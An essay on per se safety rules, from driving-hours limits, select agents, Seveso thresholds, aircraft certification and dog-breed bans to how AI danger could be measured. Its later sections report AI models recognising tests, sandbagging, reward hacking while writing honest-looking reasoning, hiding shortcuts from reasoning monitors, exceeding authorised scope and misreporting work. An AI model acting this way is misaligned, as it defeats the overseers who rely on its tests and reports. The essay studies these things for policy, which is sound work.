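An American lorry driver may not drive more than 14 hours after starting work, however alert the driver feels. Like the drink-driving limit, this rule applies whether or not anyone is hurt. Lawmakers have written similar rules for dangerous germs, chemical plants, aircraft and types of dog, and some work much better than others.

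### Driving hours

Up to 20% of American bus and large-lorry crashes may involve a tired driver, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The police have no breathalyser for tiredness, so the law limits drivers' hours instead. A driver carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, according to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American lorries. All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of starting work, and the driver must take a half-hour break after 8 hours of driving.

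Both the driver and the employer must obey the limits on driving time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2021) forbids a company to "permit or require" a driver to exceed them, which matters because the company usually decides when a delivery is due. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the penalties include fines and an order to stay off the road until the driver has rested.

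Hours are an imperfect guide to tiredness. A driver can legally start work after spending ten hours off duty awake with a sick child, but a well-rested driver who reaches the limit ten minutes from home has to stop. The exact limit is also hard to justify. In *Hours of Service of Drivers*, FMCSA says it had favoured a limit of 10 hours but kept 11 because it couldn't definitively show that 10 would be better.

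For decades drivers recorded their own hours on paper. Levinson (2023) writes that since the 1930s drivers, employers and customers have evaded the limits on driving hours whenever those limits got in the way of making money. In December 2017 the government therefore began to require electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and keep records that are hard to falsify. It expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

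FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) compared lorries with and without recorders at 11 companies, before the devices were compulsory. Lorries with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes but only 5.1% fewer preventable crashes. If recorders work by keeping tired drivers off the road, preventable crashes should have fallen the most, so the lorries with recorders may have been safer for some other reason. The sample came mostly from large companies and included too few fatigue-related crashes to show an effect on those.

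The compulsory devices allowed a better test. Scott, Balthrop and Miller used as a control group eight large companies that had installed recorders years earlier. *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the University of Arkansas' summary of their study, reports that violations of the hours limits fell by 43% among firms with a single lorry. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes among small companies didn't fall, and may have risen.

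The likely explanation is that many drivers earn more by covering more miles, so they drove faster when they could no longer stretch the working day. Enforcement was probably the problem with Scotland's alcohol limit, but it wasn't here. Material Handling & Logistics' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst hours violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than 50% once the agency enforced the requirement strictly. The roads didn't become safer even though drivers obeyed the rule. The data end in September 2018, however, so the study can't show whether drivers later slowed down.

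Speed limiters on heavy vehicles could have tackled the speeding directly, but FMCSA's *Supporting America’s Truck Drivers* (2026) announces that regulators have withdrawn a proposal for them. The agency argues that forcing lorries to go slower than the traffic around them is dangerous. It is also running two pilot programmes to test whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. Another approach is to change what drivers gain by hurrying. BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* reports research that links higher pay to fewer crashes, though only in some labour markets.

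### Listed germs and toxins

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded in 2002 with two laws on "select agents", the germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Anyone who knowingly keeps one without registering can go to prison for up to five years, even if it never leaves storage.

The federal select agent rule applies to any laboratory that has a listed agent, except for small amounts of some toxins, so nobody has to estimate the danger in each case. The laboratory must register and accept inspections, and everyone with access to the agent must pass a security check. The laboratory must also report any theft, loss or release, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) gives Congress the totals.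 The programme can suspend a laboratory's registration or refer the laboratory to investigators.

In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 197 inspections and refused access to 17 people. Laboratories reported no thefts and 215 releases. Most of the releases hurt nobody. One worker fell ill, but the illness didn't spread. In 2024 the program described laboratories as compliant overall and said none of that year's incidents posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

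This is a good record, but the assessment comes from the programme itself, and there are no unregulated laboratories for comparison. The disaster that Congress feared most is also very rare. If the rules had no effect and deadly attacks happened once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 30% chance of none in the 24 years since 2002.

The rules also have gaps. Ricin is a listed toxin, but anyone can make it from castor beans, and people have posted it to American politicians several times since 2002. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist who worked with it lawfully at an army laboratory, so registration alone wouldn't have stopped him. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that another army laboratory had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead for about a decade. Inspectors had missed the mistake, and an internal review at the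 CDC, the public-health agency that helps run the programme, noted complaints that inspectors varied in skill and approach. After the army's mistake, regulators required laboratories to prove that their methods for killing samples work.

### Chemical plants

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant released a cloud of toxic dioxin over Seveso, a town in northern Italy. The European rules that followed, named after the town, apply to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. The rules divide these sites into a lower and an upper tier, which for chlorine start at 10 and 25 tonnes.

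An operator can't escape by holding a little less than the limit of several substances. Officials add up the fractions, and the rules apply if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + ... ≥ 1

q is the amount of each substance on the site and Q is its threshold. Suppose a plant holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. The lower-tier thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. Neither amount reaches its threshold, but 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the plant is in the lower tier.

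Operators in both tiers must tell the authorities what they hold and write a policy for preventing major accidents, according to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022). Upper-tier operators must also prepare an emergency plan and a safety report. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires the safety report to show that the operator has identified the possible accidents and taken the necessary measures against them.

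The operator has to propose and defend the precautions for each site, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the right ones. But officials still need enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must close the site. They closed 67 sites between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6% of the total, according to the European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). In 2022, however, 21% of public authorities' emergency plans for upper-tier sites had not been tested for more than three years. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic.

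The Commission counts 62 major accidents over the four years, about one a year for every 700 sites. (Its conclusion gives a higher figure, 22 a year, apparently by including near misses.) The total will probably rise, because investigators can take two years to publish a report. The Commission presents the low number as evidence that the rules work, but it has no similar sites outside the rules for comparison. The Commission had earlier found, in a summary on EU Monitor's website, that countries with shortcomings in applying the rules did not have more major accidents as a result. Either the neglected duties matter less than the Commission thinks, or accidents are too rare for the difference to show.

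### Aircraft

An airline may not carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft until a regulator has approved the aircraft's design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety standards, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate, which the airline must keep valid by maintaining the aircraft. If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type, even if none has crashed.

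On large airliners, any system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. This figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided this risk equally among them.

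Nobody can confirm such a small number by testing, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This result is correct only if the failures are independent, and the manufacturer must also know which failures are dangerous for it to be useful.

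Boeing underestimated a hazard in the 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing didn't class a false activation as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Having a company prove its own product safe makes use of the company's knowledge, but its mistakes can get through if nobody independent checks its work.

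Certification can't reveal dangers that appear only in service, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew who crashed.

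The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, unlike a drunk driver who gets home safely and would only risk punishment by confessing.

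The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training account for some of the drop, and nobody knows how much certification or reporting contributed.

Data on near misses are also useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years, including 85 times within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the records but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

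### Types of dog

In England and Wales it is a crime to own any of five types of dog without a certificate of exemption. The government added the fifth, the XL Bully, in February 2024. An owner who wants an exemption must neuter, microchip and insure the dog, and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public (Hogue, Howell and colleagues, 2026, *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*). The police can seize a dog that has no exemption.

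The law identifies XL Bullies by their appearance. A dog that meets about two-thirds of the physical criteria counts as one whatever its pedigree, according to a behaviourist in Countryfile's *Two years on*. This makes it hard for owners to know whether the law covers a crossbred puppy, and for officials to know how many dogs it covers. The government expected about 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners registered more than 50,000. The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025) cites a police forecast that kennel and vets' bills would total over £25 million in one financial year.

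Countryfile reports that offences involving dogs rose by 4% in 2024, to 32,568, but Vet Times' *XL bully ban repeats past failures says leading vet* reports that deaths fell from 15 in 2023 to 8 by mid-November 2024. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and the dates of inquests affect them. Official figures also don't record which types of dog were responsible, according to the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?*. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the government still said the XL bully ban protected the public, but accepted that the government needed to do more.

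Older bans offer better evidence. In 2010, Denmark banned 13 breeds and required most dogs of those breeds that people already owned to wear a muzzle and lead in public. Dog bites treated at a hospital in Odense fell by 15% after the ban, according to *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018). But nearly all of the fall was in private places, where the muzzle rule didn't apply. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers found no statistically significant effect. Their estimate for bites in public ranges from a 36% fall to a 105% rise, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit.

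*Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024) compared 48 postal areas that restricted some breeds with 94 that didn't. Areas with restrictions had 104 emergency visits for bites per 100,000 people, and areas without them had 99. Wyker and Gupta also found no benefit when they matched the areas on population, housing and dog ownership. They estimate that if the banned breed caused 15% of bites, a town would have to ban 6,667 dogs to prevent one visit a year. Both work for an animal charity that opposes breed bans.

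That last figure looks far too high. It matches 100,000 residents divided by 15 visits, which would make it a number of people, not banned dogs. If those residents owned 2,000 dogs of the banned breed, removing those dogs would prevent one visit for every 133 removed, provided nobody bought an equally dangerous replacement.

Some evidence from Canada supports pit bull bans. Before Winnipeg banned pit bulls in 1990, its rate of hospital admissions for dog bites was 29% higher than that of Brandon, a smaller city nearby. Afterwards it was 10% higher. Admissions are a fairer test than minor bites, because supporters of bans mainly want to prevent serious injuries. But other differences between the two cities may explain the change, and most studies elsewhere have found no benefit.

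Banning a few types of dog can do little to reduce the total number of bites, because most come from popular breeds that remain legal. A researcher in Vet Times' *Call to action following increase in dog attacks* warns that breeders can quickly breed traits into or out of a type, so a dog could lose the banned appearance but keep its strength.

Instead of targeting a breed, the law could judge the individual dog and its owner. *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026) describes a paper by a criminologist who wants the law to focus on irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation. British law already covers a dog of any breed that is dangerously out of control, including one that bites nobody but gives people good reason to fear injury, but this applies only once the dog is already threatening someone.

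Acting earlier would require a reliable test, which doesn't exist yet. Hogue and colleagues explain that British courts accept evidence from assessors who need no training in risk. Some assessors provoke the dog by taking away its food with an artificial hand, but tests in animal shelters have been poor at predicting how a dog will behave in a home. Hogue and colleagues want assessors to use a structured list of evidence-based factors, covering the owner and the home as well as the dog. This is sensible, but somebody still has to develop the list and show that it predicts bites. Individual judgement is more relevant than breed, which is a poor proxy but easy to apply, but it is currently unreliable.

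### What makes such rules work

The five rules differ in what officials measure and in how people can get round them.

| Rule | What officials measure | How people can get round it | Does the law ban the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving hours | Time at work and at the wheel | Driving faster, or using a lorry from before 2000, which needs no recorder | Only beyond the limit |
| Select agents | Possession of a listed germ or toxin | Making a toxin at home, or using a germ that isn't on the list | No, registered laboratories may keep them |
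| Seveso | Tonnes on the site | Splitting stock between sites | No, but the operator must control the risk |
| Aircraft | Whether a design meets safety standards | Making optimistic assumptions about failures | No, once the regulator has approved the aircraft |
| Dog types | Appearance | Breeding equally strong dogs that look different | Yes, apart from exempted dogs |

A measure works best when it is closely tied to the danger. The amount of chlorine at a site is a good measure because chlorine itself poisons people, and a site with twice as much can release twice as much. A driver's alcohol level is nearly as good, because alcohol directly impairs the driver. Hours worked are a less direct measure, since long hours only make tiredness more likely, and a dog's appearance is an even weaker guide to how dangerous it is.

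A rule's effect on safety also depends on what people do to stay within it. A plant that cuts its chlorine from 11 tonnes to 9 avoids the Seveso duties but also makes its worst possible leak smaller, though it may need more deliveries, which carry their own risk. A lorry driver who speeds to finish within 11 hours replaces one danger with another. Legislatures can't prevent every such response, but they can look for it after the rule takes effect, as Scott, Balthrop and Miller did.

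A law is easier to obey when people have a safe alternative. A drinker can take a taxi, and someone who wants a dog can choose another breed. A lorry driver who is paid by the mile still loses money by resting, even when the law limits driving hours. The person with the duty must also be able to fulfil it. The American hours rule does well here because it binds the company that sets the schedule. A breed ban does less well because a dog owner may not know what a puppy will look like when it grows up, and so whether the ban will cover it.

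Four of the rules allow something useful but control how it is handled. Hospitals and cities need chlorine, and researchers need dangerous germs to develop vaccines. A ban makes more sense when people give up little by obeying it, which is why the law can forbid drunk driving. Banning certain types of dog is harder to defend, because owners are attached to their dogs and most dogs of a banned type never seriously hurt anyone.

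The best evidence is about the two rules with the most doubtful benefits, limits on driving hours and breed bans. Researchers could compare companies that already had recorders with those that didn't, and towns that banned a breed with those that hadn't. They can't do the same for chemical plants or airliners, because almost every large chemical plant in the EU is under the Seveso rules and every airliner needs a certificate. Major disasters are also too rare for a change in their number to show quickly whether a rule works. Regulators of rare disasters therefore depend more than others on reports of near misses, and on someone having the authority to act on them.

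## What could be measured in an AI system as alcohol is measured in a driver?

Nobody has found a single quantity in an AI system that tracks danger as closely as blood alcohol does for a driver or the amount of chlorine does for a chemical plant. Developers and regulators use several imperfect measures instead.

| Measure | What it records | When | Who usually measures it | How the result can mislead |
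|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in training | Before and during training | The developer | A small model learns from a larger one's answers |
| Capability evaluations | Tasks the model can complete | During training and before release | The developer, with some outside testers | Testers don't try hard enough, or the model underperforms |
| Behaviour tests | How often the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions | Before release and in use | The developer, with some outside testers | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
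| Strength of safeguards | How often harmful requests or actions get through | Before release and in use | The developer and the attackers it hires | Testers try only familiar attacks |
| The developer's practices | Security, monitoring and handling of incidents | At any time | The developer, or assessors it admits | The company withholds evidence |

### Training compute

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For most language models it is roughly

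C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Ten thousand of the chips commonly used in 2024 would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations and most of a year to perform 10²⁶.

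A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before there is a model to test. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained why compute appealed to governments. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a government can stop a buyer from getting chips, and a few companies dominate several steps in making them.

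That paper comes from a time when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs bigger. Sastry and colleagues already listed efficiency gains as a weakness of compute rules. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let developers train more models above the threshold, including some that were no longer near the frontier.

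Developers also now rely more on computation after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. California's threshold counts the computation used for this training, but not the computation used to run the finished model. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of ten. If an attacker runs it 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That attacker is far more dangerous than someone who runs the model once, though the model's training compute is the same.

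Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models to examine more closely. Compute suits this purpose because it is cheap to measure, and flagging a harmless model wastes only the time and money spent on further tests, but it would be a poor per se limit. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, are more critical, arguing that regulators fall back on compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, and that the resulting rules are broad but shallow.

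OpenAI has proposed another general measure, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit.

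Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect a better training method. But perplexity depends on which text is chosen, and a model that had seen the text in training would score too well. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should be, and nobody has shown at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous.

### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and tools, such as the ability to run code, and record what it manages to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described the company's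 evidence as preliminary.

Testing what a model can do measures the danger much more directly than counting operations does. But if testers can't get a model to do something, someone with better prompts, better tools or further training still might. A developer that wants a low score can also get one by trying less hard to make the model perform well. Wang and Barocas add that the tasks in standard tests often don't resemble what people use the models for, and that small changes in how somebody adapts a model can greatly change its behaviour.

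Perhaps the best-known measure of general ability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled about every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is still fast but getting harder to measure.

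One reason is that models outgrow the tests. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described a time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a breath test were that imprecise, a driver who tested at 0.08 could be anywhere from 0.035, which is legal in England, to 0.44, which can be fatal. METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

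The results also depend on how analysts process them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's score, but a legal limit would depend on the individual score.

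Blood with a BAC of 0.10 contains twice as much alcohol as blood with a BAC of 0.05. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit like this. A higher score usually means a better model, but doesn't show how much better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example in METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the length of tasks an AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

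Work that needs judgement is harder to score, and models seem to be worse at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. (These estimates convert scores from another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.)

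How much this gap matters depends on the danger. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked, so a model's performance on checkable tasks may be a fair guide to its ability to attack computers. That performance probably overstates how much the model could help with a long project in which mistakes are slow to show up, such as making a biological weapon.

### From a test score to an acceptable risk

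A capability threshold is a test result that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk model connects a capability to a probability by setting out the steps between them. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that an AI model makes a mass poisoning possible, and analysts expect five groups a year to attempt one. The added risk is roughly

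risk = g × b × u

Here g is the number of groups, b is the chance that a group gets the model's help despite the safeguards, and u is how much that help raises the group's chance of success. Without safeguards, b is 1, so the risk reaches the limit when u is 1 in 5,000. The capability threshold is the test score at which analysts believe a model gives that much help. If a stronger model would raise each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, its safeguards would have to keep b to 1% or less.

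The calculation is simple, but its inputs are guesses. If fifty groups would try instead of five, the safeguards would have to be ten times better, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a test score into a value for u. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the latter. In their view, a risk threshold makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more danger, but it may also encourage the company to produce low risk estimates.

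The main company frameworks use capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level that Astra reached. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In May 2025, Anthropic relied partly on testing when it decided to release Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 with Level 2.

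Official codes are more flexible. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks but could define them by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define levels of risk by capability and allows them to add risk estimates. Neither document sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

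Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) presents evidence about what Anthropic's models can do and whether they have dangerous goals, rather than just a list of thresholds. It also traces specific pathways to catastrophic harm and considers whether a model's deception could have distorted the evidence.

### Tests of behaviour

Developers also test how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat, lie or go beyond its instructions, because a model that can do serious harm may never do it, while a less capable one may be careless or deceptive.

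In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of such tests. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, and the company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

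This is a clear case of a company acting on a measurement before anyone was hurt. It also shows why developers need to measure behaviour separately from ability. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because of Astra's Critical rating, but it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. However, OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. It did the right thing, as does a driver who checks a home breathalyser and calls a taxi, but the law doesn't rely on every driver to do that.

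Most learners drive carefully with an examiner in the passenger seat. AI models may likewise behave better in a test if they can recognise one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether records came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

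Developers now check whether a model is aware of being evaluated and whether it underperforms on purpose. Google checked Gemini 4 Argon for both as part of its weapons tests. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes using a second AI model to judge how often Gemini was aware that it was in an evaluation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar check on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

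These checks depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Anthropic therefore treats written reasoning cautiously in its research on models that secretly sabotage experiments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, and the model learned to cheat on its tasks while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

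Google found that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, and the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

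Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would have recorded an improvement. Drinkers can't easily produce a similarly misleading result on a breath test, because the main ways to lower the reading, drinking less and waiting, also make them safer drivers.

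Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful to a supervisor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers hadn't yet created the benchmark that measures it.

### When the test is wrong

When few models are hazardous, even a good test can flag more safe models than hazardous ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are hazardous, and that a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average it flags 4 hazardous models and 9.5 safe ones, and misses 1 hazardous model. About 70% of the flagged models are therefore safe, although the test classifies about 90% of all models correctly.

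A pass still lowers the chance that a model is hazardous from 5% to about 1.2%, because only 1 of the 86.5 models that pass is hazardous. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose holding back a safe model does one unit of damage and missing a hazardous one does 100. The test's mistakes then do 100 + 9.5 = 109.5 units of damage. A stricter test that caught 96% of hazardous models but flagged 40% of safe ones would do 20 + 38 = 58 units, so it would be better even though it held back 38 safe models. If missing a hazardous model were only ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the original test would be better, with 19.5 units of damage compared with 40 for the stricter test.

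If the hazardous models are also the best at recognising tests, the test might catch only 40% of them. It would then flag 11.5 models and miss 3 hazardous ones. The regulator would see fewer warnings than before and might conclude that models are getting safer.

The regulator also wouldn't know the true error rates. To measure how often a test catches hazardous models, researchers need models they already know are hazardous. If they had five and the test caught four, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Researchers can enlarge the sample by training models to misbehave, and Anthropic used such trials in its pilot risk report. These trials are informative only if the faults researchers create resemble the ones that arise by accident.

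### Safeguards and the people who run them

Good safeguards reduce the harm from a dangerous capability, so testers also try to get past them. Google measures how much harmful use its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse after release.

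These tests are closer to the harm than a test of the model alone, because they cover the system that people use. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A filter can stop 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests and still fail every time against a trick that somebody has posted online. The results also apply only while the safeguards stay in place, and anyone with a stolen or published copy of the model can remove many of them.

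A regulator could instead examine the developer, including how it protects its models from theft, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and what happens when staff report a problem. These practices don't show how dangerous a particular model is, but they affect whether the other measurements are reliable. This was a problem with the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

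Outsiders find these practices hard to judge without the company's help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help rival developers. That may be a good reason, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the danger, but readers can't check the conclusions without that evidence.

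Outside assessors are getting more access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors on site can see more than those who rely on a company's answers to a questionnaire, as METR partly did for GPT-5. But the arrangement is still a pilot that OpenAI set up for itself, whereas a driver doesn't choose who carries out the breath test.

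### How close does any of this come to a breath test?

Training compute is the closest measurement to blood alcohol, because it is a single number on a true scale and an outsider with access to the records can check it. But as a guide to danger, it is more like a car's engine size, which affects what the car can do but doesn't measure anything about the driver.

Capability evaluations measure the danger more directly but much less exactly. For a narrow ability with a clear result, such as breaking into a computer, they may be good enough to trigger safeguards. Behaviour tests are the closest equivalent to checking whether a driver is drunk, but the AI system may detect the test and change its answers. Tests of safeguards are like a brake inspection. Reviews of a developer's practices are like a chemical plant's safety report, and their value depends heavily on the inspector's expertise and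 independence.

No relative-risk curve links any of these measures to catastrophic harm. The researchers in Virginia Beach could draw one for alcohol because they had thousands of crashes to study. AI has caused no comparable series of catastrophes, so nobody can say that a model above a given threshold is four times as likely to cause one as a model below it. A legislature that chose such a threshold today would have far less evidence for it than legislatures had for the 0.08 limit.

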